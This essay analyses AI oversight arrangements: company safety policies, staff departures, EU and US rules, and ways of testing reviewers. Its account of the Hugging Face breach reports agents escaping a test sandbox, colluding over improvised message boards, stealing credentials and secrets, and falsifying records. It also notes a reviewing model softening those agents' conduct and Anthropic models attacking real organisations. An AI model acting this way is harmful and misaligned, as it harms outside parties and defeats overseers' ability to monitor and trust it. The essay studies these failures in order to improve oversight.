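The rewrite kept a conditional version of the pause. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that can largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

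Critics reply that any developer could use the same reasoning. Stelling and colleagues warned, before the rewrite, that developers who measure their risk against competitors could weaken their standards together over time. Suppose two companies would each pause if the other did, but neither can verify what the other is doing. Both continue, and each can truthfully say that pausing alone would have achieved little. Anthropic's conditional commitments are meant to address this problem, but they require strong evidence about competitors' models and safeguards, which Anthropic admits in the policy it will often lack.

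Anthropic's defenders can argue that a company does more good by openly reporting high risk than by making a promise it would abandon under pressure. GovAI notes that the new risk reports let Anthropic signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high, even when it decides to proceed. This information is useful to governments, but they may not act on it, and reporting the risk does not itself make Anthropic's next model less dangerous.

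According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article that cites the Financial Times, Anthropic activated part of its safety policy in November 2026. The article also reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, and its chair, Max Tegmark, accuse Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build itself. If they are right, Anthropic is helping to create the competition it cites as a reason not to pause.

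Other companies have changed their rules with less explanation. A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, according to Stelling and colleagues. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI removed the thresholds for that reason. Anthropic at least publishes a list of changes with each version of its rules, and it had published nine versions by July 2026.

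Changes can also correct a bad rule. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. That may be true, and a company that could never revise such a rule would be unable to fix its early mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic made the policy stricter by giving the trust power to demand outside reviews.

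How much protection a written rule gives therefore depends on who can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust must agree to any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but the board could remove this requirement from the policy without the trust's consent. Requiring the trust to agree to any change in its own powers would close that gap and leave the company free to revise its tests and deadlines.

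## What happened to AI oversight when people left or systems misbehaved?

Between 2024 and 2026, people overseeing AI at OpenAI and in the US government left their posts, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations during tests. In each case, what happened depended partly on particular people and partly on the arrangements they worked under.

Like the famous rescues, these publicised cases are a biased sample. They can show how oversight fails, but not how often.

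### Departures at OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to research how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. If OpenAI closed it because they left, the team was extremely dependent on them. But a disagreement about priorities could have caused both the departures and the closure, in which case OpenAI might have closed the team under other leaders too. The team also did research and had no role in approving releases, so its closure provides little evidence of how well OpenAI checked its models.

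The head of preparedness, who leads work on measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities, is closer to an overseer. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of the role in mid-2024 and appointed Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026. Other managers or a committee could have led the work in the year and a half between, so the dates alone don't show that it lacked a leader. To judge how much the changes mattered, one would have to compare the tests OpenAI ran and the risks it found under each person in charge.

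Scandinaro previously worked on AI safety at Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company. Altman's case rests on Scandinaro himself rather than on the design of the role. If the changes depend on Altman's confidence in him, a successor may find them harder to continue. The move also shows a limit of relying on skilled people, because Anthropic lost the expert OpenAI gained, whereas both companies could use the same good procedure.

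### The US government's testing centre

The US government tests advanced AI models at a small centre in the Commerce Department. The centre was first called the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It got a new director in April 2026, who lost the job within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. In early November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

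The first director was dismissed after a few days, so his ability can hardly have mattered. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, it shows that the post gave him little protection. Fall's resignation is harder to interpret, because a director may resign for personal reasons or because he can't do the job properly, and only the second would point to a fault in the post.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August Congress began to ask why. The cause might have been the lack of a director, staff departures or an instruction from above. A rule requiring the centre to publish each report by a fixed date would have made the reason easier to find, because somebody would have had to break the rule or ask for an exception.

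Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring it more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

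Both effects are possible, but the informality is itself a problem. With a formal reporting line, Congress could at least see who had the right to instruct the centre. With an informal one, a director who resisted pressure would have no written rule to cite, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a finding had changed before publication. The centre's independence would then depend heavily on its director's courage.

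Even a brave and permanent director would have had limited power over AI companies. As Stanciuc explains, a presidential order asks developers to submit new models for review but does not require them to. A company that expected a bad result could decline.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble. The dates below come from OpenAI's August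 technical report.

| Date | Who or what noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled July's first incident did not know about the board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool | On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
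| 5 July | Monitoring systems, after agents had overloaded a shared software service | Responders took the service offline and repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It announced an attack by an unknown party, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer |
| 19 July | A security monitoring tool | Responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |
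| 20 July | OpenAI's responders, with Hugging Face's help | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and said so publicly on 21 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack about a week after it ended. Hugging Face noticed first. It had already caught and contained the attack when it made its announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned a later intrusion into its own systems. Its responders linked the two incidents because they found stolen Hugging Face credentials, some of which Hugging Face had already replaced.

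A different person could most easily have changed the outcome at the decision on 27 June. The on-call staff had traced the alert to the right test and knew that agents were using the software service to exchange messages. The breach was still two weeks away, and a more suspicious responder might have asked for the test to be stopped. However, the test was meant to measure how well agents could hack, so it was easy to accept signs of hacking as normal. Whether the staff judged badly depends on what other qualified responders would have done with the same evidence, which OpenAI's account can't show.

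The late May sighting looks more like a failure in how roles were designed. Somebody had seen both the message board and the internet access, but the information did not reach the people who needed it in July, much as the engineers' emails about Columbia never reached the mission's managers. An unusually persistent employee could perhaps have got the warning through, but the safeguard would then have depended on having such a person.

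The responders on 5 July seem to have done the security part of their job well. After finding that agents had gained administrator access, they fixed the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. But they focused on the software, and the agents that had broken into it went back to work. By 8 July the agents had regained access to the internet and built a new message board. OpenAI observes that this kind of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. A colleague who studied how AI models behave might have helped more than a better security engineer.

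OpenAI also had software that might have raised the alarm earlier by reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had made the software better at detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June.

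### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter public account says they "should have". The company is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to pause or restart an activity. The response would then depend more on the design of roles, and a responder who sees agents communicating without permission would no longer have to work out alone whether it matters or whom to tell.

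OpenAI now requires the software that reads models' reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates a model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Alerts go to researchers as well as security engineers. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring did not warn the researchers running the test, a weakness this change addresses.

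The most specific new rule gives responders 30 minutes after one of the most severe alerts to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Previously, the activity continued unless someone found a reason to stop it.

On 19 July, about two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. No one had yet tried to stop the tests. If the new rule had applied and the alert had counted as severe, responders should have paused the tests more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

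The rule might also have changed the decision on 27 June. Agents really were probing the network, so the alert was not a false alarm, and "we know which test this is" would not have been a sufficient reason to continue. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and people have to judge how severe an alert is and then carry out the pause. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown, which would remove the second step.

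An order to stop everything may take time to carry out. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. Six days later, the company found and shut down another version. An officer with authority to stop everything would therefore also need an accurate list of what is running.

### Limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited two independent organisations, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at the company, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Their scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned changes. The warnings in May also fell outside the dates they were asked to cover.

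Information about the organisation's part in events therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI has published much that is embarrassing, which makes its account more believable, but the company still had an interest in how readers would divide the blame among unforeseen behaviour, weak procedures and named managers.

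METR's outside inquiry was partly independent. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted in the report. The investigators also admit that some of their judgement calls were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. A regulator with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

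The investigators had another problem with independence. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They did not notice the model lying, but said they weren't confident they would have detected it. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and that some of its summaries made those agents' behaviour sound more innocent than it was. A different model might have made different mistakes, which would have made the check more independent.

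Agents had also tampered with the evidence by inserting false entries into about 7% of the records, though the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. Better-hidden entries would fool even a skilled reviewer, so overseers need some records that the agents can't alter.

### Anthropic's undetected incidents

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began a review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

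The incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months, but staff found them within about a day of looking. This suggests the problem was how reviews were arranged rather than anyone's skill. Anthropic's automated reviews took place after the tests had finished and generally covered only a sample of test records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents either.

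Sampling works badly for rare events. Anthropic eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs, and only six of them were involved in the three incidents. If it reviews a random share *s* of runs and always recognises an incident when it sees one, then:

chance of finding at least one of the six runs = 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶

A 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including at least one incident, and a 10% sample about 47%. Even a perfect reviewer checking a 10% sample would therefore probably have missed them all. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office argued that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too strong, since a sample could have included one by luck, but Anthropic has not shown that its normal checks would have caught them.

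The cause was a misunderstanding. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to an outside company called Irregular, was connected, and neither company noticed. Each could have checked the connection before the tests and examined the records more thoroughly afterwards. The case resembles the hiring example in which two overseers could each leave the responsibility to the other. More careful staff at either company might have prevented the incidents, but so would a rule naming one person to test the connection.

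Anthropic's other problems that year do involve individual judgement. Automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, such as ones a model could solve by cheating, and human reviewers decided what to do about each flag. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

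These reviewers may have been careless, or they may have had too much to do. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% for problems and required a new review of every task it had repaired. To tell carelessness from overwork, Anthropic would need to compare how many flags reviewers with similar workloads wrongly dismissed. Its remedy so far is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should help in either case.

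The same weakness could affect OpenAI's 30-minute rule. A responder who can keep a test running by declaring a false alarm may do so too readily, especially after several alarms that really were false. By contrast, under Anthropic's new protection for its hacking tests, software that detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access blocks the action and ends the task before it alerts a person. A tired responder therefore can't let the agent continue by being slow. But the software has to recognise the attempt, and people have to choose what it looks for.

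Anthropic also asked outside testers to adopt new procedures. Before each test, they should check that the environment has no internet access unless the test requires it, and that the task is possible. During the test, a monitor should end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope. These safeguards are role-based, but Anthropic needs some way of knowing whether the testers follow them.

Another lapse shows that a working automatic safeguard can fail if it isn't applied everywhere it is needed. Anthropic has filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Such a filter works equally well whoever is on duty, but only where somebody has switched it on. OpenAI's monitoring software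 had the same limitation in July. A company that relies on automatic safeguards therefore needs someone to keep checking for places where they are missing.

Anthropic's explanation of the three break-ins changed as it investigated. In July it saw them as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' motives. By the end of August it blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it has since added tests for such behaviour. The people who ran the original checks may have been highly skilled, but they had no test that recreated the situation in which the models misbehaved.

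### Holding back a model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra before release after internal tests. It had already paused part of its training on other new models in August, at what it described as significant cost. These decisions show that a company can slow down despite commercial pressure when its own evidence is bad enough.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether a person or a rule was the effective safeguard, because either could have led to it. If OpenAI followed its normal process, the Safety Advisory Group's review was role-based, but the final decision still depended on leaders who were free to reject its advice. If a written limit required them to hold the model back, different leaders would probably have done the same.

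The timing may also have made it easier to hold back the model. Two months earlier, the company had publicly admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so another failure would have been especially damaging. Leaders who hold back a model in those circumstances might release a similar one after two years without an incident. A fixed rule would be most useful then, if the leaders had not already weakened it.

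Controlling releases also does not address the risks from models used internally. An internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so even a perfect release review would not have prevented the breach. To stop it, someone needed the authority, the information and the willingness to halt a test that was already running.

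## Does the law ask for capable people or for defined posts?

The European Union's AI Act will require many organisations to assign capable people with real powers to oversee AI. It would probably not have covered OpenAI's hacking tests, because it generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market. For systems in use, it is more specific about what overseers must be able to do than about how their posts should work.

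The Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. When an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The main oversight rules cover *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine.

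In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened one of the Act's oversight provisions and postponed the others.

| Provision | What it requires of people | What it requires of the post or system | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | AI literacy, at no guaranteed level | Measures to help staff learn | Already applies |
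| Article 14 | Nothing directly | Means to understand, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 14(5), on remote biometric identification | Competence and training | Authority, and two separate confirmations before any action | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(2) | Competence and training | Authority and support | Same dates as Article 14 |

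### A weaker duty to train staff

The AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new versions of Article 4 together. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

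Suppose a company gives 100 employees a course and 40 of them fail the test at the end. The old wording would have required the company to do more for those 40 or explain why it couldn't. Under the new wording, the company has arguably done enough. The Omnibus justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

The change may reduce safety only slightly, since the physicians in Pakistan were still easy to mislead after 20 hours of AI training. But Article 4, the Act's general duty to support learning, is the only one of these four provisions that already applies. Until December 2027, it is therefore the only one that binds a company that puts an untrained person in charge of a high-risk system.

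### Powers for the overseer, few rules for the post

Article 14 is mainly about the design of the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system safely, for example with a stop button. These features remain when the overseer changes. However, enabling people to resist automation bias does not show that they do, and a provider might satisfy this part of the article with a clear warning that most overseers ignore.

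A stop button is of little use to someone who needs her manager's permission to press it. The European Commission's *Article 26* leaves this problem to deployers, who must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence leaves with the person, but authority and support can belong to the post. The article doesn't require this, so a deployer could give both personally to an engineer it trusts. When she left, it would have to authorise someone else, as NASA did under its first system of technical warrants.

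Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Neither article requires an overseer to be independent of the people whose work she checks, protects her from dismissal, or requires a deputy. If the post falls vacant while the system is in use, the deployer is presumably breaking its duty to assign oversight, but neither article provides for the system to be switched off automatically.

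The rule is stronger when a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk covered by the Act. The deployer must then suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This duty belongs to the organisation, so it continues when staff change, but it still depends on somebody noticing the danger.

The word "necessary" will be hard to apply. A recruiter might have a certificate, an override button and permission to use it, but also 400 applications to review in one morning. She could reasonably argue that she lacks the necessary support, and her employer could reply that the Act sets no minimum time per application. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems are high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The Omnibus requires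 those later guidelines to cover Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The answer also depends heavily on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the recruiter has her certificate and her button, but only an experiment could show how many wrongly rejected applicants she reinstates.

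### Two confirmations for a biometric match

Article 14(5) comes closest to a fully role-based safeguard. It covers *remote biometric identification*, in which software identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces, for example, with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. If one of the two posts is empty, the deployer can't act.

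The rule doesn't specify that the second person must be unaware of the first person's verdict, although the second check can lose much of its benefit if it depends on the first. "Separately" could mean independently, or just that each person confirms the result herself. A police force that wanted the full benefit would have to hide the first verdict from the second person, whether or not the law required it.

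Police forces may not have to follow the rule. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where requiring two confirmations is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the exception covers some of the uses where a second check matters most.

### Systems that escape the rules

The Omnibus postponed the oversight rules for high-risk systems, originally due to apply from August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Some systems may avoid the rules for much longer. For example, if a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that model, and employers can keep using it, without meeting the high-risk rules unless the tool's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must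 comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The grace period gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged. An employer with a ten-year-old tool could have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer, while a competitor with a newer and possibly safer tool would have that duty.

The Omnibus also separates the rules on design from the rules on people in two areas. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission can limit Article 14 where product law already gives at least equal protection, but it can't limit Article 26 in this way. For machinery, it must write new rules that reflect a list of provisions, which includes Article 14 but not Article 26. A factory might therefore receive a machine that is easy to oversee but have no duty under the AI Act to put a competent person in charge of it, although other workplace laws may require one.

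### The EU's code for the most advanced models

The articles on high-risk systems mostly cover particular uses of AI. The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose* models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which applies to the most advanced of these models. The chapter calls for developers to have more clearly defined posts than those in Article 26.

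According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), one of a developer's commitments in the chapter is to assign roles for overseeing serious risks, owning them, monitoring them, and providing assurance that the controls work. The last three roles roughly match the three lines of defence that banks use. The developer also commits to adequate resources, a healthy risk culture and protection for whistleblowers.

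Internal audit was almost entirely missing from most of the published safety frameworks, so a company that followed the commitment would have to add it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the commitment into a written policy, with headings for responsibilities, resources and culture. Responsibilities are the easiest of these to check from outside, because the check is simply whether the company has named someone.

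The code is voluntary. Its chairs and vice-chairs describe it as one way for developers to comply with the Act, and a developer that refuses to sign can show compliance by other means. The Act's legal duties are compulsory. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission enforces them from August 2026. A signatory that ignored the commitment would therefore not automatically break the law, but it would have to show that it met its legal duties in some other way.

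### Disclosure and audits in the United States

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies much more on companies to design their own oversight. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that AI companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them choose their safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

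This approach avoids locking a bad arrangement into law while the technology is changing quickly. But it also lets a company's own document largely determine which posts exist. If the document is as vague about decision-makers as Google DeepMind's framework was, officials can't easily tell whether the company has done what it promised. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed these documents should be. Asking each company who can block a release, who can overrule that person, and who takes over when the post is vacant would add only a few lines.

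Singer and colleagues recommend that California build up its capacity for evaluating AI, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. Their report has no legal force. The contributors' experience is useful, but some have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law they discuss, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

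According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit is a role-based requirement because it falls due whether or not anyone at the company is worried. Its value will still depend on the auditors' skill and access.

At the national level, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On paper, these structures are better defined than anything in Article 26 of the EU's Act, but a company could abandon them without breaking the law.

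Lawmakers may have good reasons for being vague about posts in binding rules. The AI Act covers both OpenAI and a school with one piece of marking software, and a rule that suits OpenAI could make no sense for the school. This argument is much weaker for laws that apply only to a few very large developers, because all of them could afford an independent risk officer and a deputy.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

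Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks many laws require overseers to do something they can't. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He found that these policies rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests they can't.

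Green's second objection is that such policies can make matters worse. A human overseer makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and vendors and government agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses 10% of the families who are entitled to a benefit. The agency believes that its reviewers will correct nine out of ten of these errors, leaving 1% of families wrongly refused, and decides that this is acceptable. If the reviewers correct only three out of ten, 7% of families are wrongly refused. The reviewers have still reduced the harm, but without them the agency might have rejected the algorithm. In that case, the promise of oversight led to more harm than the oversight prevented.

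Green wants *institutional oversight* to replace human oversight as the main protection. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. It would also have to show evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work, whereas the law now assumes that overseers are capable. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

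The AI Act contains two small steps in this direction, though neither amounts to public approval. Some deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights, but they carry out the assessment themselves. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database, and this rule works even if the overseer is inattentive.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too strong if it means that overseers are useless. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave the right rating almost half the time even when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Some failures may also come from working conditions. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An agency could fix that by hiring more reviewers.

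His proposal is more convincing than the claim because it asks for evidence in each case, so an agency with good overseers could pass. The harder problem is who judges the evidence. Members of the public and elected councillors usually know less about an algorithm than the agency that wants it, so they would face the difficulty Weber saw for ministers who depend on their officials.

### Laux and institutionalised distrust

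The legal scholar Johann Laux shares Green's doubts about overseers but focuses on improving the institutions around them. Jauhiainen (2025), in *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him describing effective implementation as one of the "big regulatory questions of our time". Laux proposes to *institutionalise distrust*, which means assuming that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and designing institutions that limit the damage.

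Democracies restrain politicians with elections, courts and divided powers, so voters don't have to find perfectly honest leaders. A company could restrain its release reviewer in a similar way by making her write down her reasons, having a second person share the decision, letting others appeal against it, and limiting her term.

A single fixed term that the company can't renew or cut short would combine a limited term with the protection that long tenure gives an officer who stops dangerous work. The reviewer couldn't lose her post for an unwelcome decision and would have no reappointment to worry about. The company would lose excellent reviewers as well as careless ones at the end of their terms, but it wouldn't have to tell them apart.

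Distrust has other drawbacks. Each extra signature takes time, and a second decision-maker may make the first less careful. Article 26 goes to the opposite extreme by relying on the deployer to choose a competent overseer and to know whether it has done so.

### What individual review is still for

Defenders of individual review can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. Someone denied a job or a benefit by an algorithm may want a person to hear her side, explain the decision and reverse it if it is wrong. An institution that approved the algorithm two years earlier can't do this.

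This kind of review is also easier than constant monitoring. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 applicants. An overseer who checks every decision has to find 50 errors among 1,000 mostly dull cases. Now suppose 60 rejected applicants complain, 30 of them rightly. Half the cases the reviewer sees are errors, and each case comes with an argument from someone who knows the facts. Even if she misses 30% of the errors, she will correct 21.

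The other 20 wrongly rejected applicants get no help, because they didn't complain. Some of them may not have known that software was involved. Under Article 26, deployers will have to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them. This should lead to more complaints, though people with little time or confidence will probably still complain less often.

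Individual review can also make somebody answerable for a decision. Jauhiainen argues that holding overseers accountable makes them process information more thoroughly and perform better. Her bachelor's thesis reviews earlier research and has no data of its own, so it is weak evidence about AI oversight. The idea is plausible, because an overseer who expects to have to explain a bad approval has a stronger motive to avoid one. But an overseer without enough time, information or authority can't act on that motive, and holding that person accountable mainly gives the employer someone to blame.

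Accountability and appeals therefore don't answer Green's objection to adopting a bad algorithm. Even if a council accepted his argument in full, held a public review and approved only a well-tested benefits system, the system would still wrongly refuse some families, who would need to reach an official with the power to pay them.

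## How can an organisation find out whether a safeguard depends on its occupant?

Green wanted agencies to show that their human oversight works before they rely on it, and other industries already collect such evidence. Airports insert images of bombs into X-ray scans, banks make staff in sensitive posts take two weeks off, nuclear plants re-examine their operators every year, and some chemical plants test whoever is on shift. An AI company could adapt these methods to compare its reviewers with one another and with their deputies.

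### Planting faults

Many airports use *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises an alarm, a message reveals that the item was planted, and the screener inspects the bag again without it. A message also appears if the screener misses the item, and the software records the result either way.

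In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the planted threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But screeners overall caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted ones. A screener who catches 90% of planted threats will therefore probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

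To test a release review in the same way, someone outside the review team could copy a serious fault from an old test report into a new one. If the reviewer signs the report, the person who added the fault has to step in before the release. The reviewer then reads the new report without the added fault, since it may have faults of its own. The company would also have to test her deputy and other qualified people, because it can't tell from one person's results how much the safeguard would change without her.

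### Telling skill from luck

Two equally good reviewers will rarely get identical scores. If a reviewer's true miss probability is *m* and the company plants *n* faults, luck alone spreads her measured miss rate by:

standard deviation due to luck = √(*m* × (1 − *m*) / *n*)

Suppose a company tests a group of reviewers on 100 planted faults each, and they miss 10% on average. Luck alone would give their miss rates a standard deviation of about three percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is about three points, luck can explain all the differences between the reviewers. If it is six points, luck accounts for about a quarter of the variance (3² out of 6²), and the rest probably reflects real differences between them.

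That share is the *reliability* of the scores. Buser and colleagues estimated it by randomly splitting each screener's results in half and checking whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 planted images per screener, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. The researchers consider 0.7 good enough for a first impression or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if the result can affect someone's job.

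The company should also compare each reviewer's miss rate in quiet and busy periods. If one reviewer's rate is 5% in quiet months and 30% before big launches, and her colleagues' rates rise in the same way, the safeguard depends more on workload than on who holds the post, so replacing her would do little good.

The more alike two reviewers are, the more planted faults it takes to tell them apart. For the three invented reviewers, the table gives the number of faults each person must face for an 80% chance of showing a difference. By the usual standard, a difference counts if luck alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20.

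| Comparison | Miss probabilities | Planted faults for each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and weak | 0.05 and 0.30 | About 35 |
| Average and weak | 0.10 and 0.30 | About 60 |
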